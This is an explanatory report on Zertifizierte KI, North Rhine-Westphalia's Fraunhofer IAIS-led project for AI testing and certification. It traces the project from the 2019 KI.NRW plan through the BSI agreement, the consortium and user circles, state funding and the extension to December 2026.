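# Zertifizierte KI: how North Rhine-Westphalia's AI certification project was founded, funded and run

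## KI.NRW and the 2019 plan to certify AI

Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI") is a German research project that develops ways to test AI systems, so that examiners can judge them against common standards and eventually certify them. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, leads the project, and the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia pays for it. Work began in March 2021. The plan originated about two years earlier at KI.NRW, the state's competence platform for AI ("KI" and "NRW" are the German abbreviations for AI and the state).

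### Test, standard, certificate

Bicycle helmets illustrate the difference between a test method, a standard and a certificate. The test method is the procedure a laboratory follows: it fits the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto a steel block and measures how hard a blow reaches the head. The standard is a document in which the people concerned have agreed how high the drop should be and how hard a blow is acceptable. To issue a certificate, an independent body has one particular model tested, compares the result with the limit in the standard and confirms in writing that the model passes.

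The test method is needed to tell whether a helmet meets the limit in the standard. If there were no standard, two laboratories could choose different heights and both certify their helmets as safe, so a buyer would learn very little from either certificate.

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a November 2020 white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, defines certification for AI as a confirmation, usually for a limited time, that something meets given standards or guidelines. An independent third party must give this confirmation, which makes certification stronger than a check by the product's maker or by the customer. A quality seal (*Gütesiegel*) is looser, since anyone may devise and award one, and the manufacturers in a trade often settle the criteria among themselves.

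Heesen and colleagues also reported that hardly any recognised AI standards were concrete enough to certify against. AI did not yet have agreed test conditions and limits like those for a helmet drop test. Even so, the 2019 plan was to issue certificates within months.

### A platform for spreading AI

The original idea for KI.NRW was a network that would pool the state's AI expertise, and it did not include certification. Andreas Pinkwart, the state's minister for economics and digital affairs, announced the network in August 2018 during a visit to Fraunhofer IAIS, with its coordinating office to be in Sankt Augustin. Fraunhofer IAIS (2018) reported that he wanted to strengthen research, get its results to companies faster and make the state a leading region for training in AI and data science. Pinkwart also asked for a public debate and a reliable "ethical and legal foundation", but neither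 he nor the institute spoke of testing anything.

The state cabinet launched the KI.NRW platform at the end of 2018 and put Fraunhofer IAIS in charge of it. In Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Digitalisierung als gemeinschaftlicher Kraftakt* (2018), Pinkwart gave the founding date as 1 December. Ministerium für Kultur und Wissenschaft NRW's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Maschinelles Lernen* (2019) lists universities, research institutes, start-up initiatives and companies as participants. The state funds the platform, and its office is still at Fraunhofer IAIS. Much of its daily work is practical help for smaller firms. In NRW.Global Business' interview *AI.NRW*, KI.NRW's managing director, Christian Temath, lists free consultation hours, workshops, and visits in which experts watch a company's processes to find a use for AI.

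By May 2019, certification had been added to KI.NRW's tasks. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019) lists four tasks: strengthening research, helping its transfer into business, vocational training and public dialogue. It also calls the certification of AI systems, and with it a quality seal for trustworthy AI, central to the project. KI.NRW used the same wording in its press releases of August and October. It evidently treated the seal and the certificate as the same thing, although an organisation has to do much less to award a seal.

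In KI.NRW's *NRW will in zwei Jahren zu den Top Ten Europas* (2019), Pinkwart and Stefan Wrobel, the director of Fraunhofer IAIS, set the goal of making the state one of Europe's ten strongest AI locations within two years. So KI.NRW, which was to organise the testing of AI, existed mainly to get more companies to use AI, and the minister's case for certification closely fits that purpose.

### The announcement of 22 May 2019

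Fraunhofer IAIS's partner for the plan was the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national cybersecurity authority. At the German IT Security Congress in Bonn, the two announced that they would develop a test catalogue (*Prüfkatalog*) for the responsible use of AI applications. It was to contain concrete quality and security standards that would enable technical testing organisations to assess AI applications competently. Fraunhofer IAIS contributed its knowledge of machine learning, and the BSI its long experience in designing and recognising test standards for IT. Dirk Hecker, deputy director of Fraunhofer IAIS, pointed out that organisations across Germany already applied the BSI's criteria. A team of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers had already started work, and Fraunhofer IAIS promised the catalogue for early 2020.

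Pinkwart argued that certification would protect the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" by making reliable and safe technology recognisable. He said it would also promote free competition between suppliers and help society to accept AI, and he hoped the scheme would serve as a model for Europe.

The argument about trust is that a company buying an AI application can hardly check whether it has the properties the seller promises, because such applications often rest on very large amounts of data and a highly complex model. A neutral expert can check on the buyer's behalf. The argument about competition is that buyers can compare two products more easily once both have been tested in the same way. Both arguments depend on buyers preferring certified products, and in 2019 nobody had evidence that they would.

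In August KI.NRW called the catalogue the first of its kind in Europe. In September the parliamentary groups of the CDU and the FDP, which then governed the state, introduced a motion asking the state parliament to welcome it in the same terms (Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2019). Malta had some claim to being first, since it had set up an authority to certify innovative technology in 2018. Two years later, a survey by Heesen and colleagues found that this authority was offering voluntary certification of AI applications. In October KI.NRW (2019) made certification a main theme of its stand at the federal government's Digital Summit in Dortmund.

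### The white paper and its six fields

The first result of the work was a white paper of some twenty pages by Cremers, Englander and colleagues. *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence") set out what a certificate for AI would have to cover. Nine of the thirteen authors worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, three at the University of Bonn and one at the University of Cologne. Maximilian Poretschkin (computer science), Frauke Rostalski (law) and Jan Voosholz (philosophy) shared the lead.

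Much of the paper explains why the usual ways of testing software fail for AI. A tester normally divides a program into ever smaller units and checks each one. A trained model cannot be divided this way, and in general nobody can write down a formula for the inputs it should accept. In one of the paper's examples, a few inconspicuous stickers completely misled a system for recognising traffic signs. Testers therefore have to rely on statistical testing, in which they run the model on separate data and count how often it is right. This data should have the same distribution as the training data and the data the model will meet in use. Even a good score can mislead, as it did with an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses by a watermark in the pictures.

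The authors used this, along with existing legal and ethical principles, to derive six "fields of action" for a certificate. The overarching question is whether the application respects the law and society's values.

| Field | Question for the tester | An example of what the authors require |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | Can people use the AI effectively and by their own choice? | Users can withdraw their consent and switch the application off entirely |
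| Fairness | Does it treat everyone affected fairly? | Developers identify the groups at risk of disadvantage and define fairness as a measurable quantity |
| Transparency | Can people follow how it works and decides? | People know when they are dealing with an AI application |
| Reliability | Does it work dependably and withstand disturbances? | Operators check at regular intervals that it still works correctly |
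| Security | Is it safe from attacks, accidents and errors? | The surrounding software catches failures of the AI component |
| Data protection | Does it protect privacy and other sensitive information? | Developers analyse whether linking data could reveal who a person is |

The paper divides the fields so that, as far as possible, a different specialist can examine each one. For example, it draws the line between reliability and security by separating the "AI component", meaning the trained model and the procedures around it, from the complete application that contains it. If a manipulated input makes a pedestrian detector fail, any defence inside the component belongs to reliability. If that defence is not enough, the measures needed in the rest of the application belong to security.

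Cremers and colleagues describe how to assess fairness but do not prescribe a single measure. Developers first decide which groups must not be disadvantaged, and these can be companies as well as social minorities. They then choose a measure that suits the particular application. Group fairness requires comparable results across groups, such as the same hit rate in each, while individual fairness requires the system to treat similar individuals alike. Cremers and colleagues also want examiners to settle conflicts between fields case by case, under the legal principle of proportionality. One common conflict is between a model's accuracy and how well people can understand it.

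The white paper compares itself with the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had published in April 2019. It criticises them for being mostly general, leaving the law aside and containing nothing that could be checked. The white paper goes further on law and is more specific in places. But it sets no pass marks, and many of its requirements ask only for what is "appropriate", such as an appropriate degree of user control over the system, so an examiner could not have used it to pass or fail a product.

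The 2019 plan was for accredited examiners to work from an assessment catalogue, whose requirements were already being tested on a range of AI applications to find gaps. A first version was due early in 2020, when the first applications would also be certified. This version would have limits, for instance for systems that go on learning while in use and for the control of safety-critical applications. Special catalogues for particular areas and risk classes would come later, and regular updates would keep pace with the technology. Fraunhofer IAIS did not publish its assessment catalogue until 2021.

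### When is a certificate worth having?

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a discussion paper from spring 2020 with the same title as the later white paper, argues for caution and says certification is no cure-all. Heesen wrote it with five co-authors, including Wrobel and Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS, who were helping to develop the catalogue at the time.

One difficulty is that a certificate records the state of a product on the day of the test, while many AI systems keep changing. Even a frozen model can go wrong when the conditions around it change or a worn sensor begins to deliver bad data. Ordinary software also changes with every update, but changes in a learning system are harder to foresee. The 2019 white paper had partly acknowledged this problem by planning limits for systems that continue to learn. In their November paper, Heesen and colleagues recommended recertifying such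 systems at regular intervals, which answers this objection but adds to the next one.

Certification has fixed costs that a large company hardly notices but a start-up may not be able to bear. Pinkwart had promised more competition between suppliers. Heesen and her co-authors agreed that making products comparable could have that effect, but they also saw that an expensive test could keep small firms out of the market. This was awkward for KI.NRW, which exists to help small firms and start-ups. It was also unclear whether customers would reward the effort, since an uncertified product might be cheaper, reach the market sooner and still be good.

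The November paper proposes a way to decide which AI systems need a certificate. It describes most of them as harmless, such as the spam filter in an everyday e-mail program. The rest would be assessed for "criticality", which depends more on a system's use than on its technology and has two parts. The first is the damage the system could do to lives, rights or the environment, including how likely and severe that damage is and whether anyone could contain or undo it. The second is how much choice people have, for instance whether they can change the settings or switch to another product. The greater the possible damage and the smaller the choice, the stronger the case for an outside examination, and the deeper it should go. The paper warns against simply offsetting one part against the other, since a chance to intervene does not cancel out a danger to life.

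This case for certification is much narrower than Pinkwart's, which covered AI from Germany in general and rested on reputation and sales. On the later view, a certificate is worth its cost where a failure would do serious harm and people cannot easily avoid the system. In other cases, a voluntary label may be enough, or nothing may be needed.

The timetable had also changed by then. The spring 2020 paper's survey of current initiatives lists "CERTIFIED AI" as a five-year programme led by the BSI and Fraunhofer IAIS, with no date for a first certificate. The programme aimed to make test criteria, methods and tools ready for standardisation and to establish the testing infrastructure that Germany would need.

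## The 2020 agreement with the BSI and the project's consortium

On 24 November 2020 Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI formalised their joint work in a cooperation agreement on developing test procedures for AI. Arne Schönbohm, the president of the BSI, and Stefan Wrobel signed it, and Pinkwart attended. Zertifizierte KI, the first large project under the agreement, began a few months later with more partners and funding from the state.

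### What the agreement covers

The agreement allowed experts from both organisations to work closely together on technical tests of AI products and processes, and they hoped to establish these tests in business. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), the purpose was to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards.

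A product test examines the AI system itself, for instance its accuracy and robustness. A process test examines how a company develops the system, looks after its data and manages its risks. _Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?_ (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a paper on certificates from the consumer's side, explains why AI needs both. A product test can measure some properties precisely, but it can hardly measure whether a system respects fundamental rights, so examiners also have to look at how the developers made and justified their decisions. In critical uses, however, a good process cannot replace a product test. The paper's twelve authors include Maximilian Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS and Christine Fuß, the contact for Zertifizierte KI at DIN, the German standards body.

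The test catalogue that the partners had promised in 2019 for early 2020 had still not appeared. Wrobel now promised the first tests with companies during 2021, but the announcement gives no date for a certificate. Schönbohm explained that the test procedures had to come first because uniform standards build on them.

Fraunhofer IAIS announced the agreement and the project in the same press release, but they are separate. The agreement is between the BSI, a federal authority, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute. Pinkwart's ministry did not sign it. The project has a consortium, a fixed term and a grant from North Rhine-Westphalia. The BSI and Fraunhofer IAIS called the project the "first major undertaking" of their cooperation, which left room for others, and nothing in the announcement makes the agreement end when the project does.

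The BSI and Fraunhofer IAIS had good reason to start with this project. If they had written test procedures alone, they would not have known whether companies could afford to carry them out, or whether anyone else would accept them. According to the announcement, the procedures were to become more practical and more marketable "in close coordination" with business. For that, the two organisations needed access to the standards committees and companies willing to have real AI systems tested.

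### The consortium

Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne had already worked together on the 2019 white paper by Cremers and colleagues. The standards body DIN brought in standardisation, and RWTH Aachen University brought in business research. DIN's project page, *Certified AI*, has the most exact list of members.

| Partner | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Team for AI assurance and certification, a department of its own since 2025 | Coordinator |
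| University of Bonn | Chair of Information Systems and Artificial Intelligence (Institute of Computer Science III) | Partner |
| University of Bonn | Chair of Epistemology, Modern and Contemporary Philosophy | Partner |
| University of Cologne | Chair of Criminal Law, Criminal Procedure, Philosophy of Law and Comparative Law | Partner |
| RWTH Aachen | Chair for Innovation, Strategy and Organisation | Partner |
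| DIN | The association itself | Partner |
| BSI | The authority itself | Associated partner |
| About 25 other organisations | Various | Associated partners |

Fraunhofer IAIS leads the consortium and builds the technical equipment for testing. Its *»Scaling AI Assessments«* (2024) describes this as a "test ecosystem" of prototype testing tools and demonstrators (working exhibits that show how a method behaves). With the other partners, the institute also develops the groundwork for tests of AI applications and runs user circles, which are working groups for companies.

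Fraunhofer IAIS's *Blick in die Blackbox* (2022) listed Poretschkin, who still had that title in June 2024, as consortium leader. Poretschkin was a physicist who had worked at the University of Pennsylvania and the consultancy Bain & Company. In August 2024 the institute introduced Fabian Malms as head of the project. Malms had spent ten years in the financial sector, partly in compliance. Poretschkin may well have been responsible for the consortium while Malms ran the project at the institute. When the project closed in December 2026, Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) listed Malms as project leader and Poretschkin as head of the department for AI testing.

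Bonn's philosophers work at the Center for Science and Thought, an interdisciplinary centre for questions that involve both philosophy and the sciences. Markus Gabriel's team had already been central to the work in 2019. The Center studies what the dimensions of a certificate mean in ethics and philosophy. Examiners cannot check for "autonomy" or "fairness" until someone has defined those terms. Two of the Center's researchers, Sergio Genovesi and Julia Maria Mönig, contributed to the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence. Mönig was leading the philosophical sub-project in May 2025, according to Deutsches Museum Bonn's *KI-Verordnung und KI-Zertifizierung* (2025), and the Center lists Victor Weisbrod as the project's scientific lead. The public descriptions do not separate the tasks of Bonn's computer scientists from those of Fraunhofer IAIS.

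In Fraunhofer IAIS's 2019 announcement, Gabriel held that the ethics of an AI must be adapted to the ethical standards of the group that uses it. This position is hard to reconcile with a common standard, which is useful because it is the same for everyone. One way to do so is to fix the questions for all applications and let the acceptable answers vary with the use, much as the white paper had let developers choose a fairness measure.

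Frauke Rostalski's chair at the University of Cologne is responsible for the legal sub-project. She led the legal working group in 2019, when she was also advising the German parliament's commission of inquiry on AI. Her chair covers criminal law and the philosophy of law, and she has written on who bears responsibility when AI is involved. In 2021 she and Erik Weiss published an article on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI. Jakob Feldkamp, a researcher in the sub-project, specialises in fundamental rights, the law of AI and the links between law and psychology, according to his Steiner Verlag profile.

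RWTH Aachen represents economics and management in the consortium. It presumably did most of the consortium's analysis of the economic potential of AI certification, though Fraunhofer IAIS credits the partners jointly. The analysis is relevant to a gap in Pinkwart's original case, which assumed that buyers would prefer certified products.

DIN organises the user circles with the other partners and puts suitable results forward for standardisation, if possible at European and international level. DIN is an association, and committees of companies, authorities, researchers and others develop its standards, so the consortium can propose a standard through DIN but cannot set one itself.

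### What it means that the BSI is an associated partner

Fraunhofer IAIS listed the BSI as a project partner in 2022 and as a member of the consortium in 2026. DIN lists it as an associated partner. These descriptions are compatible, since "partner" in a press release can mean anyone who works on a project, while DIN groups the members by their formal status.

In publicly funded research in Germany, a full partner normally receives part of the grant. In return, it has to carry out the tasks in the funding application, account for the money and report its results. An associated partner usually receives no grant and pays for its own staff. Its obligations depend mainly on what it has promised the other partners, and the funder has little control over it. Neither DIN's page nor the press releases give the BSI's terms. If the usual arrangement applied, the BSI paid for its part from its own federal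 budget, and the state ministry could not require particular results from it.

The bilateral agreement therefore matters more, because in it the BSI committed to developing test procedures with Fraunhofer IAIS, whatever its position in the project. The BSI's role in the project is also more than nominal, as Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024) mentions a project working group of the institute and the BSI on the design of trustworthy AI systems.

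The BSI's looser status may even be an advantage, because a security authority that takes no project money can judge the resulting methods more credibly. But its independence is limited, since it has publicly supported this approach to certification since 2019 and helped to develop it.

### How the user circles work

The other associated partners are about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, the chemical industry and trade. DIN lists these fields but does not name the organisations. In 2020 Fraunhofer IAIS also mentioned insurers, and said that many of the companies belonged to the DAX 30, then the index of Germany's thirty largest listed companies. Companies in most of these fields, such as banks and chemical companies, are more likely to buy AI systems or build them for their own use than to sell them, so they have their own reason to want to know whether the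 systems work.

These companies take part through user circles, some for a particular industry and others for a particular technology. The plan of 2020 gave the circles three tasks, and DIN's part in the project adds a fourth step:

1. The members state what they need from a test.
2. They set the criteria for a test in practice, and the yardsticks by which to judge the result.
3. They run pilot tests on actual applications.
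4. The partners discuss the results with a wider group, check them against use cases and pass on what is suitable to standards committees.

Suppose that several banks use AI to predict which customers will repay a loan, and state that they need evidence that the system does not put older applicants at a disadvantage. They choose a measure, such as the share of reliable borrowers whom the system correctly recognises in each age group, and agree how far the groups may differ. One bank then has its own system tested. The pilot may show that the method works, or that some age groups contain too few customers for a meaningful comparison. In the second case, the circle has to revise the criterion, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of cases. DIN has a criterion worth taking to a committee only after this work, and the committee's members may still change it.

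Fraunhofer IAIS also describes the circles as the place where the project's methods reach industrial practice, so a company can learn there how to use a tool the researchers have built.

### Companies that help to write their own tests

A company in a user circle can help write criteria that an examiner may later use to judge its products. It learns early what a test is likely to require and can adapt its systems before its competitors do. A pilot test may reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. The company can also argue against requirements that would be expensive to meet or that its own products would fail.

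The project still needs these companies. The 2019 white paper called for many things to be "appropriate" without defining the term, and researchers cannot work out realistic limits without access to systems in use. But the limits may end up matching what the participants' products already achieve. Large companies might also accept procedures that start-ups cannot afford.

Baeva and colleagues write that companies that judge themselves may set the bar too low, pick criteria that suit them, test too little and monitor the product poorly afterwards. They cite a study of sustainability labels on large online shopping platforms in Germany. Only 14 per cent of the labelled products had a credible seal checked by a third party, while two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded itself. The user circles are a milder case, because their members help to write the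 criteria but do not award themselves a certificate. The risks of low standards and self-serving criteria remain relevant, since an independent examiner who applies a weak criterion correctly will still pass a weak product.

The mixed membership offers some protection against lenient criteria. Lawyers, philosophers and the BSI gain nothing from an easy test, and they can object when a criterion leaves out a risk that companies would rather not discuss. Buyers and sellers of AI also have different interests, since a company that relies on someone else's system has good reason to ask for a strict test. This protection is weakest in a circle for a single industry, where all the companies may share an interest in lenient rules. It also depends on who can block a proposal, and the published descriptions of the circles contain no voting rules.

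People affected by AI, such as loan applicants, are less visibly represented in the project. DIN speaks of a broad range of stakeholders, but the fields it lists for the associated partners are all branches of business. The academics can argue on behalf of those affected, but nobody chose them as representatives. Baeva and colleagues warn that the complexity of AI testing may sideline consumers' interests, and recommend that consumer organisations help to develop the test procedures. Consumer groups can also comment later, during standardisation, because DIN publishes the draft of a full standard for comment before adopting it. By then, however, the companies have usually shaped the proposal, and a consumer group needs time and technical knowledge to change it.

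Fraunhofer IAIS, the consortium's leader, also has an interest in the outcome. In *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), the institute announced the new department under Poretschkin, which offers companies AI tests, software to automate them and help with the AI Act. Poretschkin reported that his team had already examined many companies' applications against its own criteria. Malms, who ran the publicly funded project, had developed the institute's advisory service on the AI Act with a team of specialists. Combining publicly funded research with commercial services is normal for Fraunhofer, whose purpose is to bring research into commercial use, and experience with paying clients probably improves the methods. But the institute benefits if testing becomes common and its own catalogue becomes the reference. If it advised a company on building an AI system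 and then tested the same system, it would not be the independent third party that Heesen and colleagues require for a certificate.

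## State funding, flagship status and the timetable from 2021 to 2026

The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia funds Zertifizierte KI, and Project Management Jülich (Projektträger Jülich) administers the grant. The agency is part of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a national research centre, and runs funding programmes for federal and state ministries. DIN gives the funding code as 005-2011-0053 but does not say whether it covers the whole consortium or only DIN's share. In German joint projects, each partner often receives its own grant under its own number.

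### How the money reaches the project

The money comes from the state budget, which the parliament passes each year. In October 2019 two opposition parties, the SPD and the AfD, sent the ministry questions about the 2020 draft budget. The ministry, then abbreviated MWIDE NRW (2019), replied that it supported AI flagship projects from its general innovation funds. The same funds paid for applied research, patents, biotechnology and digital projects in smaller firms. The AfD put these funds at 14.36 million euros for 2020.

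A ministry can have an agency handle individual grants, as MWIDE NRW (2020) describes for it's OWL, a technology cluster in the north-east of the state. The ministry moved about 109,000 euros from the cluster's funding into its own administrative budget to pay for contracts with a project agency that would take over grant approval. These contracts cover the paperwork and also authorise the agency to issue official decisions. DIN does not describe Jülich's powers over Zertifizierte KI, but the partners probably apply to the agency in a similar way, and it approves the grant, pays it out and checks how they spend it.

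Section 44 of the state's budget code sets the rules for such checks. MWIKE NRW's *Gesetz über die Feststellung des Haushaltsplans des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen* (2025), a set of answers on the 2026 budget from the same ministry under its later abbreviation, explains how they work for a development agency in the Rhenish lignite area. The agency reports every year on its activities, results and spending. The ministry then examines whether the agency achieved the purpose of the grant and used the money economically. The agency receives general support rather than a project grant, but section 44 covers both. For a research project, such a check can establish that the partners did the work they had promised, but it is less suited to finding out whether anyone will use the results.

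### The size of the grant

Neither DIN's project page nor the ministry's answers to parliament in 2019, 2020 and 2025 give the total grant or any partner's share. The shares would show how much of the money went into testing tools and how much into law, philosophy and standardisation.

The most detailed figures come from October 2025, when the SPD asked which projects MWIKE NRW had supported in 2024 from one line of the innovation budget. The ministry replied with a list of twenty items. The second phase of KI.NRW received 3,261,814 euros, and four of the eight flagships received between about 0.4 and 2.5 million euros each. The largest payment, 5.5 million euros, went to LUNA, an artificial lunar landscape for training astronauts.

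Zertifizierte KI is not on the list, although it was in its fourth year for most of 2024. It may still have received money that year from another part of the budget. In 2019 the ministry had divided this group of innovation funds into two main lines and could use money from either for any recipient. The list may also be incomplete, since its entries add up to about 26.5 million euros, while the SPD put total spending from the line at 28 million.

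### AI in the state budget

The SPD had also asked in 2019 how much of the 2020 budget was explicitly for AI. The ministry said it planned to spend about 18 million euros on current and new AI projects. Its examples included KI.NRW's office, AI projects at it's OWL and a new project called "KI Zertifizierung@KI.NRW". They also included a European Blockchain Institute, so the ministry was using a broad definition of AI.

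Certification was therefore in the state's spending plans about seventeen months before Zertifizierte KI began. The ministry did not divide the 18 million euros among the projects, so the size of the later grant cannot be inferred from that total. The money was also only planned, and the same draft budget required the ministry to save almost 24 million euros across its departments. The ministry had not yet decided where to make those savings.

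The ministry wrote the six-page report *Landesförderung KI-Phase II* (MWIKE NRW, 2025) for a committee meeting on 2 July 2025. The title refers to a second phase of state AI funding, but the ministry doesn't explain in the report what this phase is, when it began or what it costs. In the list of 2024 payments, "Phase II" refers to the continued funding of KI.NRW itself, which may be what the title means.

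The July report has one short paragraph on Zertifizierte KI and is mostly about the economic case for AI. It cites an estimate by the German Economic Institute in Cologne that generative AI could contribute 67.8 billion euros to the state's economic output. It also describes KI.NRW's help for smaller companies and its online map of the state's AI organisations, which had more than 1,400 entries.

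According to the report, the state and federal governments together pay about 20 million euros a year to the Lamarr Institute, a machine learning research centre in which Fraunhofer IAIS takes part. That is roughly six times what KI.NRW received from the innovation line in 2024. The state's science ministry (MKW NRW) had announced about 126 million euros for the institute for the period to 2028 in *Neues Lamarr-Institut für Erforschung und Entwicklung vertrauenswürdiger und ressourcenschonender Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2022).

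The science ministry has also published totals for newer AI projects. MKW NRW (2026) promised about 15.4 million euros for a centre that gives universities access to generative AI, and MKW NRW's *Nordrhein-Westfalen-Plan* (2026) announced 200 million euros for a cancer research network. A total for Zertifizierte KI would allow comparison with these projects and make it easier to judge whether the results were worth the cost.

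### What flagship status means

Christian Temath of KI.NRW told NRW.Global Business that the flagships are projects in which companies and researchers use AI together to solve pressing practical problems. In July 2025, MWIKE NRW said they were meant to demonstrate what AI can do, preserve jobs and make the state's AI technology visible far beyond its borders. These broad aims include no targets for the number of jobs or companies. Any binding obligations would be in the individual grants.

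The ministry said Zertifizierte KI would produce quality standards for the trustworthy use of AI and a certification process that lets experts check the properties a supplier promises. It also said the project would ensure that the test method was feasible, marketable and acceptable to society. A research project can design a method with these aims in mind, but whether the method sells depends on companies, which don't have to use it.

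The table lists all eight flagships in the July 2025 report, with their payments from the innovation line the SPD asked about. "Not listed" means only that the project does not appear under that line.

| Flagship | Purpose | Payment in 2024 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Zertifizierte KI | Quality standards and a certification process for AI | Not listed |
| SmartHospital.NRW | A model for turning existing hospitals into "smart hospitals" | Not listed |
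| Innovative Secure Medical Campus | 5G, AI and surgical robots at University Hospital Bonn | 2,464,000 |
| Datenfabrik.NRW | Data-driven production at the manufacturers Claas and Schmitz Cargobull | Not listed |
| Hochwasserschutz 4.0 | Flood warnings for the Bergisches Land region | 1,000,000 |
| Cyber Production Management Lab | AI in manufacturing | 1,686,000 |
| KIDiHA | AI for skilled trades businesses | 364,330 |
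| KI-Navi Handel | AI for retailers | Not listed |

Going by Temath's description, seven of the eight projects each apply AI in a particular setting. Zertifizierte KI instead develops ways to examine AI that others have built.

SmartHospital.NRW, led by University Medicine Essen, is developing a step-by-step model for the digital transformation of hospitals and putting it into practice in Essen. According to an announcement on the science news service idw, the project's goal is to use the growing volume of health data for early detection, diagnosis, treatment and aftercare. The hospital can try out a new system on its own wards and see whether it helps. Zertifizierte KI can also try out a test method with a company from a user circle, but whether the method leads to certificates depends on standards committees, examiners and buyers that the project does not control.

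The two projects could still be useful to each other. A diagnostic system in a hospital is a strong candidate for certification under the criteria Heesen and colleagues proposed in 2020, because an error can be fatal and patients can rarely choose another system. The ministry's July report mentions no cooperation between the two projects.

The report also leaves out how the ministry chose the flagships. The ministry holds competitions for some of its other programmes. In one for energy research, an independent panel selected 57 projects in 2024 and 2025, with about 100 million euros of funding between them. The certification flagship seems to have been chosen differently. KI.NRW had made certification a central task by May 2019, and the ministry included it in its budget plans that October, a year before Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI signed their agreement. This sequence suggests that the state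 developed the flagship from an idea it already supported, although the ministry may still have compared it with other proposals before approving the grant.

### From March 2021 to December 2026

When Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI signed their agreement in November 2020, they expected the project to start at the beginning of 2021, as B2B Cyber Security reported. According to DIN, it began in March 2021 and was due to run for 60 months, until February 2026. An extension to December 2026 brought the total to 70 months.

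February 2026 was very probably the original end date. DIN lists it as the end of the regular term, and the discussion paper by Heesen and her co-authors had described the planned programme in spring 2020 as lasting five years.

DIN does not give a reason for the extension or mention any additional money. Funders in Germany often grant a "cost-neutral" extension, which gives the partners more time to spend the rest of the original grant, typically because they filled posts late or part of the work took longer than planned. A larger grant would instead mean that the ministry had decided to pay for further work.

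The ministry's budget makes a cost-neutral extension somewhat more likely. For 2026 the ministry planned to cut the innovation budget line on the SPD's list by almost 4 million euros. It had already dropped the last round of a biotechnology competition and greatly reduced the one before. But it said that its existing fields of innovation could continue overall, and it could have paid for an extension from another budget line.

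In 2022, after a state election, Mona Neubaur of the Greens succeeded Andreas Pinkwart of the liberal FDP as minister. Pinkwart had promoted AI certification since 2019. The ministry's new name replaced "innovation" and "digitalisation" with "industry" and "climate action".

The project kept its name, coordinator and flagship status, and it almost certainly received its extension under Neubaur. Her ministry's reasons for supporting AI were somewhat different. Pinkwart had spoken of a German quality mark and competition between suppliers, while the 2025 report, which the committee had requested under the heading of structural change, presents AI as a way to modernise the state's economy, including the region that is giving up lignite mining. The report still describes a certification process as part of Zertifizierte KI, so the change of minister does not appear to have altered the project's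 main aim.

### The double role of Fraunhofer IAIS

Fraunhofer IAIS leads Zertifizierte KI and also runs the office of KI.NRW, the platform under whose name the state funds the project. The institute has been open about both roles. Fraunhofer IAIS (2019) mentioned that it led the office when it announced the plan for certification, and *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2021), its AI assessment catalogue, introduces the platform and the project together.

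The ministry sometimes treats the KI.NRW platform and Fraunhofer IAIS as separate organisations. Its July 2025 report lists both as partners in the AI Village, an innovation campus in Hürth near Cologne. Fraunhofer IAIS also takes part in the Lamarr Institute and in a new AI computing centre in Jülich. When the ministry wants advice on AI from within the state, it will therefore often be asking people who work at Fraunhofer IAIS or cooperate with it.

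The arrangement is practical because KI.NRW's staff meet many companies that are starting to use AI, and can tell them about the user circles or pass on their questions about testing. The small firms that come to KI.NRW for free advice are the least likely to find a new test method by themselves. A separate office would have to make these contacts itself.

But the state relies on KI.NRW to represent its whole AI community, and the platform supports all eight flagships. KI.NRW's staff have a reason to give the institute's own project more attention than the other seven, or to describe its results more favourably. They may also find it hard to tell a small company that it does not need an AI test when colleagues at the same institute develop and sell such tests. There is no evidence that any of this has happened, but a company that asks KI.NRW for neutral advice should know about the connection.

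Project Management Jülich provides a safeguard for the money because Fraunhofer IAIS does not administer its own grant and KI.NRW's office does not pay the other partners. The agency's parent organisation is independent of Fraunhofer, and the agency's staff can query a cost or demand a missing report without answering to the institute.

However, the agency acts for the ministry and has to work with the ministry's aims. If the ministry took up the idea of certification on the advice of Fraunhofer IAIS, correct accounts would not show whether another project would have been a better use of the money. The agency also does not supervise what KI.NRW tells companies about certification. An evaluation by people outside both the institute and the ministry could address these questions, particularly if it asked companies whether they had used the project's methods and would pay to use them again.

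## The project's aims and what it delivered

According to DIN, the project aims to develop and standardise test criteria, methods and tools for AI systems, so that examiners can compare one system with another. The partners also want to turn the results into services that companies will buy. DIN's page is subtitled "Certification of standard AI applications", but it does not list issuing certificates among the aims.

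### The assessment catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS published its AI assessment catalogue in July 2021, well over a year later than promised. The catalogue has about 160 pages and is meant for developers who want to make an application trustworthy and examiners who have to judge whether it is. An English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), followed in January 2023.

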